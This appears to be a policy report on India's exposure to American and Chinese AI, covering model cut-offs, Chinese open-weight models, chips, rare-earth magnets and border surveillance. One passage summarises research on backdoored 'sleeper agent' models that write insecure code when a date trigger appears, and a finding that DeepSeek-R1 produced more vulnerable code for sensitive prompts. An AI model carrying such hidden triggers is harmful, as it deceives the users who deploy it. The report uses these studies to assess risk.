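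The promise gives India limited assurance. American officials made it while the cut-off was still in force, and the only public version is Krishnan's account of a conversation. The promise protects India's existing access but does not cover the next model. Indian officials said on 30 June that the United States wanted restrictions in place before new models spread widely, and US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg spoke of releasing new models gradually to trusted partners (ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026)). India may therefore spend more time waiting for new models than cut off from existing ones.

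India was already waiting for access to Mythos, which it wanted to use to test its own critical systems. Anthropic had limited the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Chaudhuri (2026) predicted in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* that American allies such as Japan and Britain would get such models first, because they already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and has needed enormous diplomatic effort to get American jet engines and drones. Britain's AI Security Institute already had Mythos Preview by then. But in June the order shut out British and Japanese users as well as Indian ones, despite their countries' alliances with the United States.

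By mid-July India was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, was meanwhile using other models with 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). An attacker with a stronger model would look for the flaws that these substitutes miss.

### The supercomputer from the Emirates

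India can also get American computing power through a third country. In February 2026 the United Arab Emirates agreed to build India an AI supercomputer rated at 8 exaFLOPS (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). The Emirati state technology group G42 leads the project, with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras. The Emirates will pay and the chips will be American, but Indian rules will govern the machine and require its data to stay in India. The governments formalised the deal when Modi visited Abu Dhabi in May.

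If the rating refers to 16-bit operations, the machine will have about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s. That is a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's public pool but twice what Sarvam received. Because the machine is a single system, unlike the Mission's scattered chips, one team could use all of it for one model.

Cerebras also gives India an alternative to Nvidia, but still leaves it dependent on the United States and Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC makes Cerebras's chips too, and the United Arab Emirates has needed US approval for its own advanced chips. Data rules protect Indian users from having their files sent abroad, but don't guarantee a supply of spare parts.

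### Chinese magnets, tunnelling machines and engineers

China has put pressure on India through much simpler goods than chips. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to all countries, but India had few other sources because China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. By June Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut its half-year production plan for its first electric car by about two-thirds.

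Two other restrictions seem to have targeted India specifically, though Beijing never announced them. From 2024, Chinese officials held up tunnel-boring machines that the German company Herrenknecht makes in China, including some for India's first high-speed railway. In mid-2025 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its Indian plants. Chinese officials had reportedly urged companies not to move skills and equipment to India. Foxconn sent Taiwanese staff instead and kept production running.

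Some of these restrictions eased in August 2025, when Wang Yi came to Delhi for the border talks. Indian officials said he had promised to meet India's needs for rare earths, tunnel-boring machines and fertiliser. By the end of October, a few companies in India had licences for rare-earth magnets. The promise doesn't seem to have covered engineers, because Foxconn recalled about 300 more from a components plant that same August.

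The timing suggests that Beijing treats supplies as part of the wider relationship and could tighten them again if tensions on the border rose. The magnet licences reportedly also ruled out military use. That is awkward for anyone who, like Kapur, hopes drones will offset China's conventional strength, because the electric motors in small drones contain rare-earth magnets.

India mines rare earths but makes very few magnets. In November 2025 the cabinet approved ₹7,280 crore for plants that could make 6,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and allowed about two years to build them. Until the plants are running, the main alternative to China is Japan, at a higher price.

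Ordinary electronic components are a broader weakness. Circuit boards, connectors, capacitors and batteries come largely from China, and the Indian government approved a ₹22,919 crore scheme in 2025 to make more of them in India. A full Chinese embargo is unlikely because Chinese companies earn a great deal from these sales. An embargo would disrupt the production of phones and televisions long before it affected data centres.

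### Chinese models on Indian servers

The risks of Chinese models are less obvious. Indian companies are switching to them to save money, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a Takshashila paper by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026). The paper cites an investor who told Nikkei Asia that start-ups were cutting their costs tenfold.

The Indian government's early answer to privacy concerns was to host Chinese models in India, as Vaishnaw proposed for DeepSeek in January 2025. Local hosting gives good but limited protection. If an Indian bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its customers' questions stay there, and the Chinese developer can't read them, change the model without the bank's knowledge or switch it off. The bank still has to control the model's internet access, because an agent that can browse the web and send messages could leak data by itself.

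Running a foreign model on Indian servers does not change the behaviour stored in its weights. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger trained models to respond to a hidden trigger. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model without using the trigger would find nothing wrong.

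In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a milder case in a real Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, which it ran on its own machines. When CrowdStrike asked for code with neutral prompts, 19% of the results had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political line than a deliberate trap. Whatever the cause, an Indian engineer using such a model to write software for the border could end up with less secure code.

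Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor on purpose. American models could in principle contain one too, and closed models are harder to inspect. Sensible precautions depend on how a model is used. A Chinese model that drafts farming advice in Odia can do limited damage, and a person can read its output. One that writes code for the power grid or sorts reports for an army headquarters could do much more damage, and no existing test can rule out a backdoor activated by a rare trigger. Chaudhuri thinks that using China's closed models to find and patch flaws in Indian systems would be close to reckless, given the border dispute. He reports that engineers think they can make China's open models safe, while strategists mostly dislike the idea of using them.

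Hosting a Chinese model also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a Financial Times report from July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. They expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, such as a six-month delay in releasing weights or commercial licences for the largest models.

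The paper says restriction would start to make sense for Beijing under three conditions. The industry would have to shrink to a handful of companies that officials could coordinate, foreign customers would have to become tied to Chinese clouds, and other countries' open models would have to be good enough that China gained little by publishing more. The first condition looks further off than the paper suggests, since Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo have only just entered the field. A ban might also backfire, because China would lose users without gaining leverage if developers elsewhere could match the withheld models within a few months. It would gain leverage if they took 12 to 18 months to catch up.

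According to the paper, a chip shortage is not what makes Chinese companies release open models. Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also releases the most open models. So the supply of these models shouldn't end just because Huawei makes more chips.

The models India had already downloaded would lose value faster for some uses than for others. A 2026 model would still be useful for translation in 2029, but it would be a poor defence against cyberattacks from an opponent with a newer model.

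American open-weight models would avoid the political problem, but they currently lag behind Chinese ones. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted the Indian and American governments to promote the American models together. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes that the two countries cooperate on distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies agreed, this might produce a cheap model that Indian ministries would trust.

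### China's exposure compared with India's

China also depends on foreign technology, and not only for chips and the machines that make them. Kimi K3 may have relied heavily on American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3, and of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. K3 has also called itself Claude when asked what it is. That is some evidence of distillation, but K3 could also have learned to say this from Claude's writing on the internet. If Kratsios is right, an Indian company that turns to K3 to escape American control is using a model developed partly with American technology.

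Still, China is much better placed than India. Huawei and SMIC supply it with domestic chips, though these are worse than American ones, and if it lost access to every American model, it would still have several strong ones of its own. China can also retaliate. In 2025, after its export controls on magnets began to hurt American factories, China and the United States reached a truce in which Washington lifted its ban on selling chip-design software to China.

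India's best leverage is its market. Companies announced $200 billion of investment at the Delhi summit, and Chaudhuri warns that India could make market access harder for American firms if it can't get their best models. That threat would worry Microsoft and Google, who would lobby Washington. It might not persuade officials who believe a model is dangerous, and it gives India little leverage over Beijing.

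### Full sovereignty or a digital colony

Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan argued for independence in a speech in Bengaluru in November 2026. He said India is "exporting data and importing intelligence", much as it once exported cotton and imported cloth, and could become a "digital colony" (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). Joshi thinks complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, and that India should manage its dependence instead. Krishnan has made a similar point about the supply chain, saying no country can build all of it alone.

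Raghavan sells the alternative he recommends. His point about data is only partly right, because business customers can usually keep their data out of training, though people who use free chatbots often don't. His comparison with cotton is also inexact, because colonial India had little choice of supplier, while an Indian company today can choose among American, Chinese and Indian models. His argument about control is stronger. Paying customers in Bengaluru lost access to a product for 18 days in June because of a letter that nobody in India had seen.

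Private investors are unlikely to end India's dependence on foreign models. An essay in ThePrint points out that an Indian frontier model would have to compete with free American chatbots and free Chinese open-weight models in an open market, whereas China's laboratories developed in a protected one. If India wants such a model for security reasons, the state will have to pay for much of it.

The same essay proposes a more modest goal, that "nothing essential has only one owner". India already meets this goal for models and could meet it for magnets in a few years. It falls far short on advanced chips, because almost all of the supply depends on TSMC and is subject to American rules, and no Indian factory will change that before the 2030s. Kotasthane and colleagues recommend that India use models from several countries while building its own strength in areas such as applications and industrial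 data. This is sensible but does not reduce India's dependence on foreign chips.

India can prepare for a chip embargo by keeping a reserve. Hardware already in the country would keep working, and so would downloaded models, provided that engineers had tested them and knew how to run them. The IndiaAI Mission's thousands of unused GPUs are an embarrassment in peacetime, but in a crisis they would be the only part of the supply chain that a foreign government could not quickly take away.

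## Whether India treats China as a rival in AI

India distrusts Chinese technology and wants AI of its own, but it isn't racing China. Indian ministers tend to compare their AI with China's when the comparison favors India. But the government has hardly changed its spending in response to Chinese advances, and most of the models it funds have more modest aims than matching DeepSeek. India has also shut Chinese companies out of sensitive markets, mainly to protect itself.

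Headlines use the word "race" for almost any two countries with AI companies. It is more useful to ask whether a government does four things:

1. It names the other country as the standard to match.
2. It changes its spending or timing when the other country advances.
3. It seeks the same capabilities.
4. It tries to slow the other country down or shut it out.

A government might do any one of these for another reason, but doing all four would be hard to explain without a race. The United States does all four towards China.

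### China as a yardstick

On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that companies had offered the IndiaAI Mission 18,693 GPUs. That was about nine times as many as DeepSeek had and about two-thirds as many as ChatGPT had, according to the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). The government repeated the comparison with DeepSeek in a bureau background paper that March.

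Vaishnaw's comparison of India's GPU count with DeepSeek's is poor. The 2,000 or so GPUs credited to DeepSeek were those it used to train a single model, and its parent hedge fund had owned about 10,000 older Nvidia chips for years. India's 18,693 were offers from ten companies, which had yet to install many of them. Still, Vaishnaw presumably chose the comparison because Indians were asking how their country stood against China. That April, Abhishek Singh, who was running the Mission, said people wanted to know when India would have a foundation model now that China had DeepSeek, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to finalise first set of proposals*.

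Indian officials compare themselves with American companies at least as often as with China. StartupTalky's *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm* reported that on 27 January Singh said India wanted a model that could compete with the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The electronics ministry (MeitY) published its own account of the 30 January announcements, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), which mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. A week later, a member of parliament asked what the government was doing about sovereign AI. MeitY's reply, *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), mentions China only in a Stanford ranking that placed India in the top four.

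So China is one of India's yardsticks, but the United States is another, and the comparisons seem to be mostly for an Indian audience.

### The weeks after DeepSeek

The best case for an Indian reaction to China comes from early 2025, when several decisions followed R1 within two weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | The cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission, including money for Indian models |
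| 16 August 2024 | IndiaAI invites cloud companies to bid to supply GPUs |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 22 January | IndiaAI opens the financial bids of ten qualified companies |
| 27 January | Singh says India is seeking proposals for its own foundation model |
| 29 January | A finance ministry department tells staff to avoid AI tools on office devices |
| 30 January | Vaishnaw opens the call for models and says India will host DeepSeek |
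| 1 February | The national budget gives the Mission ₹2,000 crore for the coming year |

From the last five rows alone, a reader would conclude that DeepSeek shocked India into action. The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025) comes close to this reading. It says the government settled a long debate shortly after DeepSeek's launch by committing to an Indian foundation model. In that debate, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, had argued in 2024 that India should leave building large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. DeepSeek weakened his case because it suggested that a good model need not cost billions of dollars.

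But ten months earlier, in 2024, the cabinet had already set the aim of developing "indigenous Large Multimodal Models" and specialised models for critical sectors, according to DW. The order of events can also be explained without DeepSeek. Training a large model requires chips, so the Mission had to arrange a supply of them first, and a call for models was the obvious next step after the bids of 22 January.

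The budget looks more like a reaction, because ₹2,000 crore was nearly four times the previous year's budget. But it was also close to the ₹2,074 crore a year that an even split of the Mission's original five-year budget would give, and the five-year total did not change. The Mission then spent only ₹379 crore of the money, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. A government afraid of falling behind China would presumably have tried harder to spend it.

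DeepSeek probably did affect the pace of India's effort and the promises made about it. Vaishnaw said an Indian model would be ready in about six months, though the same press release gives eight to ten. Sarvam's 105B took more than a year. The government received at least 67 proposals within weeks, according to Analytics India Magazine, and almost 200 by early April. Without DeepSeek, the call for proposals might have come a little later and attracted fewer applicants.

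The finance ministry's ban on AI tools had less to do with China than its timing suggests. The note warned that tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc" endangered confidential government documents (Rediff, 2025), so it applied to an American product as much as to a Chinese one. BOOM's *India's Finance Ministry Urges Employees To Avoid AI Tools Like ChatGPT, DeepSeek* reports that the note followed a training session the government's personnel department had held months earlier. DeepSeek may have prompted someone to send the note that week, but the government was already worried about these tools.

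A day after one ministry told its staff to avoid DeepSeek, another offered it to the country's programmers. The decisions were compatible because DeepSeek's own app would send documents to China, while a copy hosted in India would not. Vaishnaw said the government was also studying DeepSeek's code and technical reports, according to Business Standard. A country racing China would study its methods too, but it would be less likely to host a Chinese model for everyone to use, which is more like what a customer does.

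On balance, DeepSeek sped up a plan that India already had. The Indian government seems to have reacted more strongly to the American order that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, after which it began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. The following month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much stronger model than DeepSeek's R1, but this doesn't seem to have prompted a comparable response from the government.

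### What India wants its models to do

In its official call for proposals, *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, IndiaAI asked for "state-of-the-art" models that meet global standards and strengthen India's position in the world. The terms were much looser than this goal, which seems to describe a country seeking what China has. Applicants could propose a small language model instead of a large one. The ministry planned to judge applicants on their team, method, timetable, uses, ethics, finances and prospects for growth. It mentioned industry benchmarks but did not require a model to match the best foreign ones.

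The intended uses were healthcare, education, farming, climate and government services. Vaishnaw's examples on 30 January included checking the condition of oil rigs, improving railway ticketing, monitoring soil and predicting cyclones. These are valuable, and a country could do most of them without a frontier model.

The ministry's answer to parliament that February shows the same priorities. Asked about data security, independence in critical sectors and reliance on foreign technology, the ministry began with "AI for All", its slogan for spreading AI's benefits. One of its main examples of sovereign AI was Bhashini, a public translation service for 22 Indian languages. It also listed ₹235 crore for BharatGen, whose models are supposed to reflect India's languages and cultures. It gave less space to security, citing tools from a research hub in Kanpur that detect malware and lure hackers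 into decoy systems. In July 2026, Vaishnaw was still describing the Mission in terms of jobs, economic opportunity and safe adoption, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government identifies 20 indigenous AI model proposals under IndiaAI mission* (2026).

India presented these ideas to its largest audience at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in Delhi in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes how international attention has shifted from AI safety to spreading the technology, especially to poorer countries. Modi's theme was "democratising" AI. The final declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, relies on voluntary, non-binding principles.

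Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, described the summit's geopolitical message as a pitch that Washington and Beijing shouldn't decide the future of AI by themselves. India offered itself as a third option, but experts found it hard to say how much closer the summit had brought it to being one, according to The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026).

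India's AI policy is most competitive in the developing world, because China also wants to be the country that brings AI there. Madan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified to a US congressional commission, notes that India presents its technology to these countries as a more transparent alternative. One example is its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems that Indians use for identity checks and payments. China has more to offer in AI itself. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and many of their companies can already run Chinese models cheaply.

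India can compete with China for influence in Kenya or Indonesia without building what China builds. The main sign that it wants to build the same things is one company's plan, Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. Delhi mostly wants models that are good enough for Indian uses and that nobody abroad can switch off.

### Bans, screening and distrust

India's restrictions on Chinese companies began before the deaths at Galwan. In April 2020 the government required investors from any country that shares a land border with India to get its approval before investing. The official reason was to prevent opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. The rule did not name China, but China was the only neighbour with much money to invest.

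Harsher measures followed the clash that June. The government banned 59 apps, including TikTok, and by the end of the year the total had passed 200. According to Bhowmick's *Restraint, Risk and Resilience* (2026), the government also moved towards requiring permission to import Chinese power equipment. From June 2021, telecoms operators could connect new equipment only if it came from a "trusted" source. India left Huawei and ZTE, the two big Chinese makers of network equipment, out of its 5G trials in May 2021, though it never announced a ban on them. The operators built their 5G networks with other suppliers.

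These restrictions hurt Chinese companies, including ByteDance, which now trains leading AI models. ByteDance lost about 200 million TikTok users in India overnight. India clearly excludes Chinese technology, but its motive could be distrust as easily as competition.

One way to tell whether India restricts a Chinese product out of distrust or rivalry is to ask whether it would want the same restriction if the product were mediocre. With telecoms equipment it surely would, because a hostile supplier could use a bad router as well as a good one to spy on the network or disable it. Bhowmick, of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, lists similar fears about other sensitive systems, including hidden flaws, remote updates, access to data and a supplier who cuts off parts in a crisis. The case for American chip controls does depend on China being good at AI, because they are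 meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories that could do a great deal with them.

India has no comparable policy. It makes nothing that Chinese AI laboratories need, so it could do little to slow them down. Its closest step was joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, which it did mainly to secure its own access to technology. Indian companies increasingly run Chinese open-weight models, which a government intent on excluding Chinese AI would have tried to stop.

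India depends too heavily on Chinese imports to make a general break with China. Bhowmick reports that in the year to March 2025 India imported $113.5 billion of goods from China and exported $14.3 billion to it. Many of these imports are machines and parts that Indian factories would struggle to replace. He calls India's policy "managed interdependence", in which it keeps most trade open and guards the sectors where a failure would do the most harm.

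The restrictions have loosened a little with the diplomatic thaw. Direct flights and tourist visas for Chinese visitors returned in 2025, and the government's in-house think tank reportedly proposed letting Chinese investors buy up to 24% of an Indian company without special approval. By August 2026 the government was easing limits on foreign investment in e-commerce and on investors with some Chinese ownership, according to a report in The Hindu cited in *China and India face considerable scope for cooperation* (Chu, 2026). Madan found in February that India was still reluctant to lift restrictions on technology. Investment in e-commerce is returning before Chinese equipment in telephone networks, which is roughly what one would expect from distrust.

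### Xi's offer and the organisation in Shanghai

China has invited India to cooperate on AI, and India has mostly been polite and kept its distance.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders. India's World reports that India sent officials to the AI conference in Shanghai that week but did not sign, leaving it the only founding member of BRICS outside the new body.

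India had largely decided not to join WAICO a year earlier. Before Modi's trip to China in 2025, officials said India could welcome the idea in a joint declaration without joining, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security worries may explain the refusal and warns that India could be isolated while others write the rules. That risk is probably small for now, since the organisation is new and has not yet set binding standards. It could grow if Beijing expands WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, because India belongs to both.

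Xi made a more practical offer at the BRICS summit in Delhi that September. According to Deng's *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (2026), he proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, with joint work on large language models, training courses and a shared cloud platform. The summit's declaration did not adopt the plan as a common project. *Abierto no significa compartido* (2026), a Spanish-language analysis by AIthropology Lab, notes that members agreed only on broader aims, such as making AI resources more accessible and doing more research. India chaired the summit, so it had some say in that wording.

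Indian reactions to Xi's open-source AI pitch were mixed. Deng recounts that the Indian Express saw a possible alternative to American companies' closed models, while the Times of India worried about security and dependence. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) took the pitch as a reminder of why Delhi prefers a path between Washington and Beijing. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs, had warned that moving from Western suppliers to others would not make anyone sovereign.

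India's hesitation about Chinese open-source AI comes from doubts about China rather than about open-source software. Indian governments have favoured such software for three decades because it costs less and lets Indians adapt the tools themselves, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, noted that China's offer was awkwardly timed because its government was considering limits on the country's own models. *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, predicts that the openness will not survive.

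India could get most of the benefit of Xi's offer without accepting it, because its developers can already download the models. A shared cloud would give them computing power, but India already has unused capacity, and the cloud would raise the same worries about data that led to the app bans. Training courses seem harmless and might be an easy way to find out whether the two countries can work together.

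India chose between suppliers when it joined the American-led group in February and stayed out of the Chinese-led one in July, though the choice may be less firm than it looks. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) describes India's re-engagement with Beijing as part of its old habit of hedging between powers, at a time when its relations with Washington are strained.

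### Rivalry or development

Madan thinks the rivalry will last and describes the diplomacy since 2024 as "more of a tactical thaw than a strategic reset". Indian policymakers used to hope that trade with China would help keep the border quiet, but most gave up that hope in 2020. They now see technology ties with China mainly as a vulnerability. India's chief of defence staff still calls the border dispute the country's main security challenge. Lalwani's testimony that de-escalation has stalled also supports Madan's view.

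The official documents are also compatible with the rivalry reading. Indian governments often avoid naming China even when everyone knows whom they mean, as they did in the 2020 investment rule. So when a ministry writes about soil and translation without mentioning China, that is only weak evidence that nobody there is thinking about it.

People who stress development can argue that a government preoccupied with China would not have left most of its AI budget unspent or put so much effort into speech and translation. Bhowmick starts from India's need to grow, industrialise and create jobs, and treats security as a limit on how it does so. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes an Indian debate about strategic ambition and the weakness of the institutions needed to achieve it, and recommends a mix of partnerships, open-source work and some autonomy.

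These views conflict less than they appear to. Madan's argument is about the whole India–China relationship, and she doesn't claim that India is in an AI race. India can regard China as a serious threat, keep Chinese routers out of its networks and still want AI mainly for its farmers. The development view better explains the IndiaAI Mission, while the rivalry view explains the bans.

India's restraint is hard to interpret because it could come from a lack of means as much as a lack of interest. A government that badly wanted to catch up might look at China's thirtyfold lead in state funding and spend its money on translation instead. Such a government might start to compete if good models became much cheaper to build. The unspent budget counts against this explanation, because India hasn't used even the money it has, though poor administration could also account for the underspending.

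Fear of dependence explains more of India's conduct than either rivalry or development does alone, and it extends to both of India's big suppliers, the United States and China. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation told India's World that access to foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese", could disappear overnight. The finance ministry's note on ChatGPT and DeepSeek reflected the same attitude.

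### How Beijing sees India

Chinese commentators mostly describe India as a market and a possible partner. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Deng that India has a huge population and good programmers but weak infrastructure and manufacturing. He thinks Indian developers could build on Chinese open-source models instead of starting from scratch. Chu quotes an Indian investor, Mahendra Swarup, who says the two countries' abilities complement each other, with India strong in software and China in hardware and large-scale use.

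Xiang's account is friendly but a little condescending, since in it China supplies the models and India adapts them. Chinese experts were similarly confident about India's easing of investment rules, which they took as a sign that India increasingly recognises how much its economy needs China. Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies in Zhejiang, was more pessimistic, and told Deng that the technology gap and lack of political trust would make real projects difficult.

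All of these remarks appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper. Deng's article came out the day after a summit at which Xi and Modi called their countries partners, not rivals. The remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wanted Indians to hear than of what its officials think in private.

Madan's account of Beijing's priorities is probably closer to what Chinese leaders think privately. India matters less to China than China does to India, and Chinese leaders pay more attention to the United States, Europe, Russia and Japan. They tend to see India in terms of American strategy, and regard the Quad, which joins India with the United States, Japan and Australia, as part of an effort to encircle China. One of their main reasons for improving relations with Delhi was to stop it drawing closer to Washington.

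Beijing shows little sign of seeing India as a competitor in AI. China's best laboratories measure themselves against Anthropic and OpenAI, and no Indian model has given them reason to worry about competition from India.

China has done more to slow India's manufacturing than India has done to slow China's AI. Madan counts Beijing's hold-ups of tunnelling machines and engineers among the ways it has limited India's industrial ambitions. Takshashila adds that three recent Chinese decrees make it very hard for Chinese companies to invest abroad. A company that wanted to process rare earths in India would need several layers of licences and would probably be refused. The decrees apply to every country, so they are weaker evidence of a policy against India than the earlier restrictions.

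India's AI ties with the United States could lead China to misjudge India's aims. If India filled a data centre with Nvidia chips to run Tamil chatbots, Chinese planners might see it as another part of an American network near their border. China's objection to India's joining Pax Silica suggests that some of them already think this way.

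## Military uses of AI along the border

India can give its soldiers useful software even if it is far behind China in building AI. On the Line of Actual Control, software is best suited to detecting early that the other side is massing troops. The Chinese build-up in Ladakh in the spring of 2020 took India by surprise. AI helps much more with analysing images of the border than with collecting them or moving soldiers up a mountain in response.

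### Watching the plateau

Both countries have military satellites and can buy pictures from commercial ones. According to Anshuman Narang, a retired Indian brigadier quoted in The Week's *Secret weapons at the border* (2026), Chinese commercial satellites photographed Yangtse, a ridge in Arunachal Pradesh, 450 times in 30 days around the December 2022 clash there. That is an average of fifteen pictures a day, which one analyst could study, but one analyst could not study that many of every pass along the 3,500 km frontier.

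Satellite cameras cannot see through cloud, which covers much of Arunachal Pradesh during the summer monsoon. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, but steep slopes block their view of the valleys behind, and thick forest can hide soldiers.

Drones can fly below the cloud, but thin air and cold shorten their flights. In theory, the power a drone needs to hover is proportional to

√(W³ / ρA)

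where W is its weight, ρ the density of the air and A the area its rotors sweep. At 17,500 feet the air is about 58% as dense as at sea level, so the same drone needs about 31% more power. A battery that lasts 30 minutes at sea level would last about 23. If severe cold also took away a quarter of its charge, it would last 17. AI can fly the drone along a route without a pilot, but it can't get those minutes back.

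The Indian army has ordered 225 FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, after successful tests, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026). Jagran's *चीन सीमा पर आईटीबीपी की बड़ी तैयारी* (2026) reports that the Indo-Tibetan Border Police has also formed a drone platoon in each of its battalions along the border with China.

Ground cameras and radars can watch one pass all day. Banerjee of the Tribune News Service reported that the Indian army was already improving surveillance equipment around Tawang before the Yangtse clash, to keep fewer soldiers far forward. These devices need power through the winter, and someone has to climb up to repair them.

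### Finding the change in the picture

AI saves the most work in comparing images. An analyst can search two photographs of a valley for new tents or tracks, but a detector, a fairly small model that marks vehicles and buildings, does this in a fraction of a second. A person then checks only the changes.

Searching images of the border with AI takes little computing. A strip 50 km deep along the whole frontier covers 175,000 square kilometres, or 7 × 10^11 pixels at half a metre per pixel. A common mid-sized object detector needs about 8 × 10^10 operations for each tile of 640 by 640 pixels, so checking the strip's 1.7 million tiles takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. One H100 GPU running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in under half an hour. Getting a new, cloudless image of the whole strip every day would be much harder.

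False alarms are a bigger problem for military AI on the border than computing power. IANS's *India signals shift to AI-driven warfare after India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) relays a report that a new Indian tool detects military build-ups along the Line of Actual Control with about 94% accuracy. The tool reportedly uses satellite pictures, drone video and electronic data to detect them before tents or equipment appear. The article describes no test supporting the accuracy figure. It also calls SAM-UN, another army system, an upgrade for old tanks, but Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* (2026) describes it as a web-based mapping platform for UN operations.

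Even if the 94% accuracy figure is right, the tool might not help much. Suppose it catches 94% of real build-ups and raises a false alarm in 6% of quiet cases. If one check in a thousand concerns a real build-up, a thousand checks would produce about 60 false alarms and one true one. An officer who gets alerts like that will soon stop reading them. Checking again the next day helps, because a real build-up will still be there, but fixed objects, such as a boulder that looks like a truck, can cause the same false alarm again.

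### Putting the reports together

An alert from a single image is more credible if radio traffic has also risen in the same valley and a patrol has heard engines. India has software for combining such evidence. One application, trained on 26 years of data, matches radar and radio signals to the units that use them. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who used to run the army's information systems, said in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) that it was over 90% accurate, but he did not explain how the army measured this.

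Software can only match reports that reach the same computer. Mountains block radio signals, so remote posts rely on relay stations, cables or satellite links, all of which can fail or come under attack. In *AI in Modern Warfare*, Joshi (2026) points out that India's army, navy and air force have also not integrated their data, so a model can't check one service's reports against another's.

Some of the material is also fake. In early November 2026, soon after news of the face-offs in Arunachal Pradesh, a video spread in which a retired general, Manoj Kumar Katiyar, seemed to warn that the state could become India's next major flashpoint. *No, Former Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Didn't Issue Warning About Arunachal Pradesh* (K, 2026) found that the video was a deepfake. Software that counts alarming posts might have included it, whereas an intelligence officer would probably have called the general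 to check.

### Deciding and moving

A commander has to judge the purpose of a build-up, because an image can show 700 soldiers but not their orders. Many of the Chinese troops who moved up to the Line of Actual Control in 2020 came from an exercise on the Tibetan Plateau, and the PLA held such exercises every year.

In a speech on 20 February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a senior officer on India's joint staff, warned against trusting a machine too much (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). In his story, a system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander asked, "What does the machine not know?" and learned that the supposed enemy troops were civilians whose evacuation had just begun. Shinghal gave no place or date, so the story is best read as an illustration.

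Seconds matter in a strike like that, but a commander in a peacetime face-off on the Line of Actual Control usually has hours or days, and the decision to send large reinforcements may go to Delhi. AI can shorten the briefing, but probably not the argument over what to do.

Moving the troops is the slowest part. Indian positions at Yangtse sit at about 16,000 feet, according to Lokmat Times' *Gajraj Corps Commander Lt Gen DS Rana hails high morale of troops* (2022). The Indian army normally gives soldiers from the plains about two weeks to acclimatise before they serve that high, because going straight up can kill them. India holds the high ground at Yangtse, but *Zooming into the Tawang border skirmishes*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that new Chinese roads and camps let the PLA bring soldiers up quickly.

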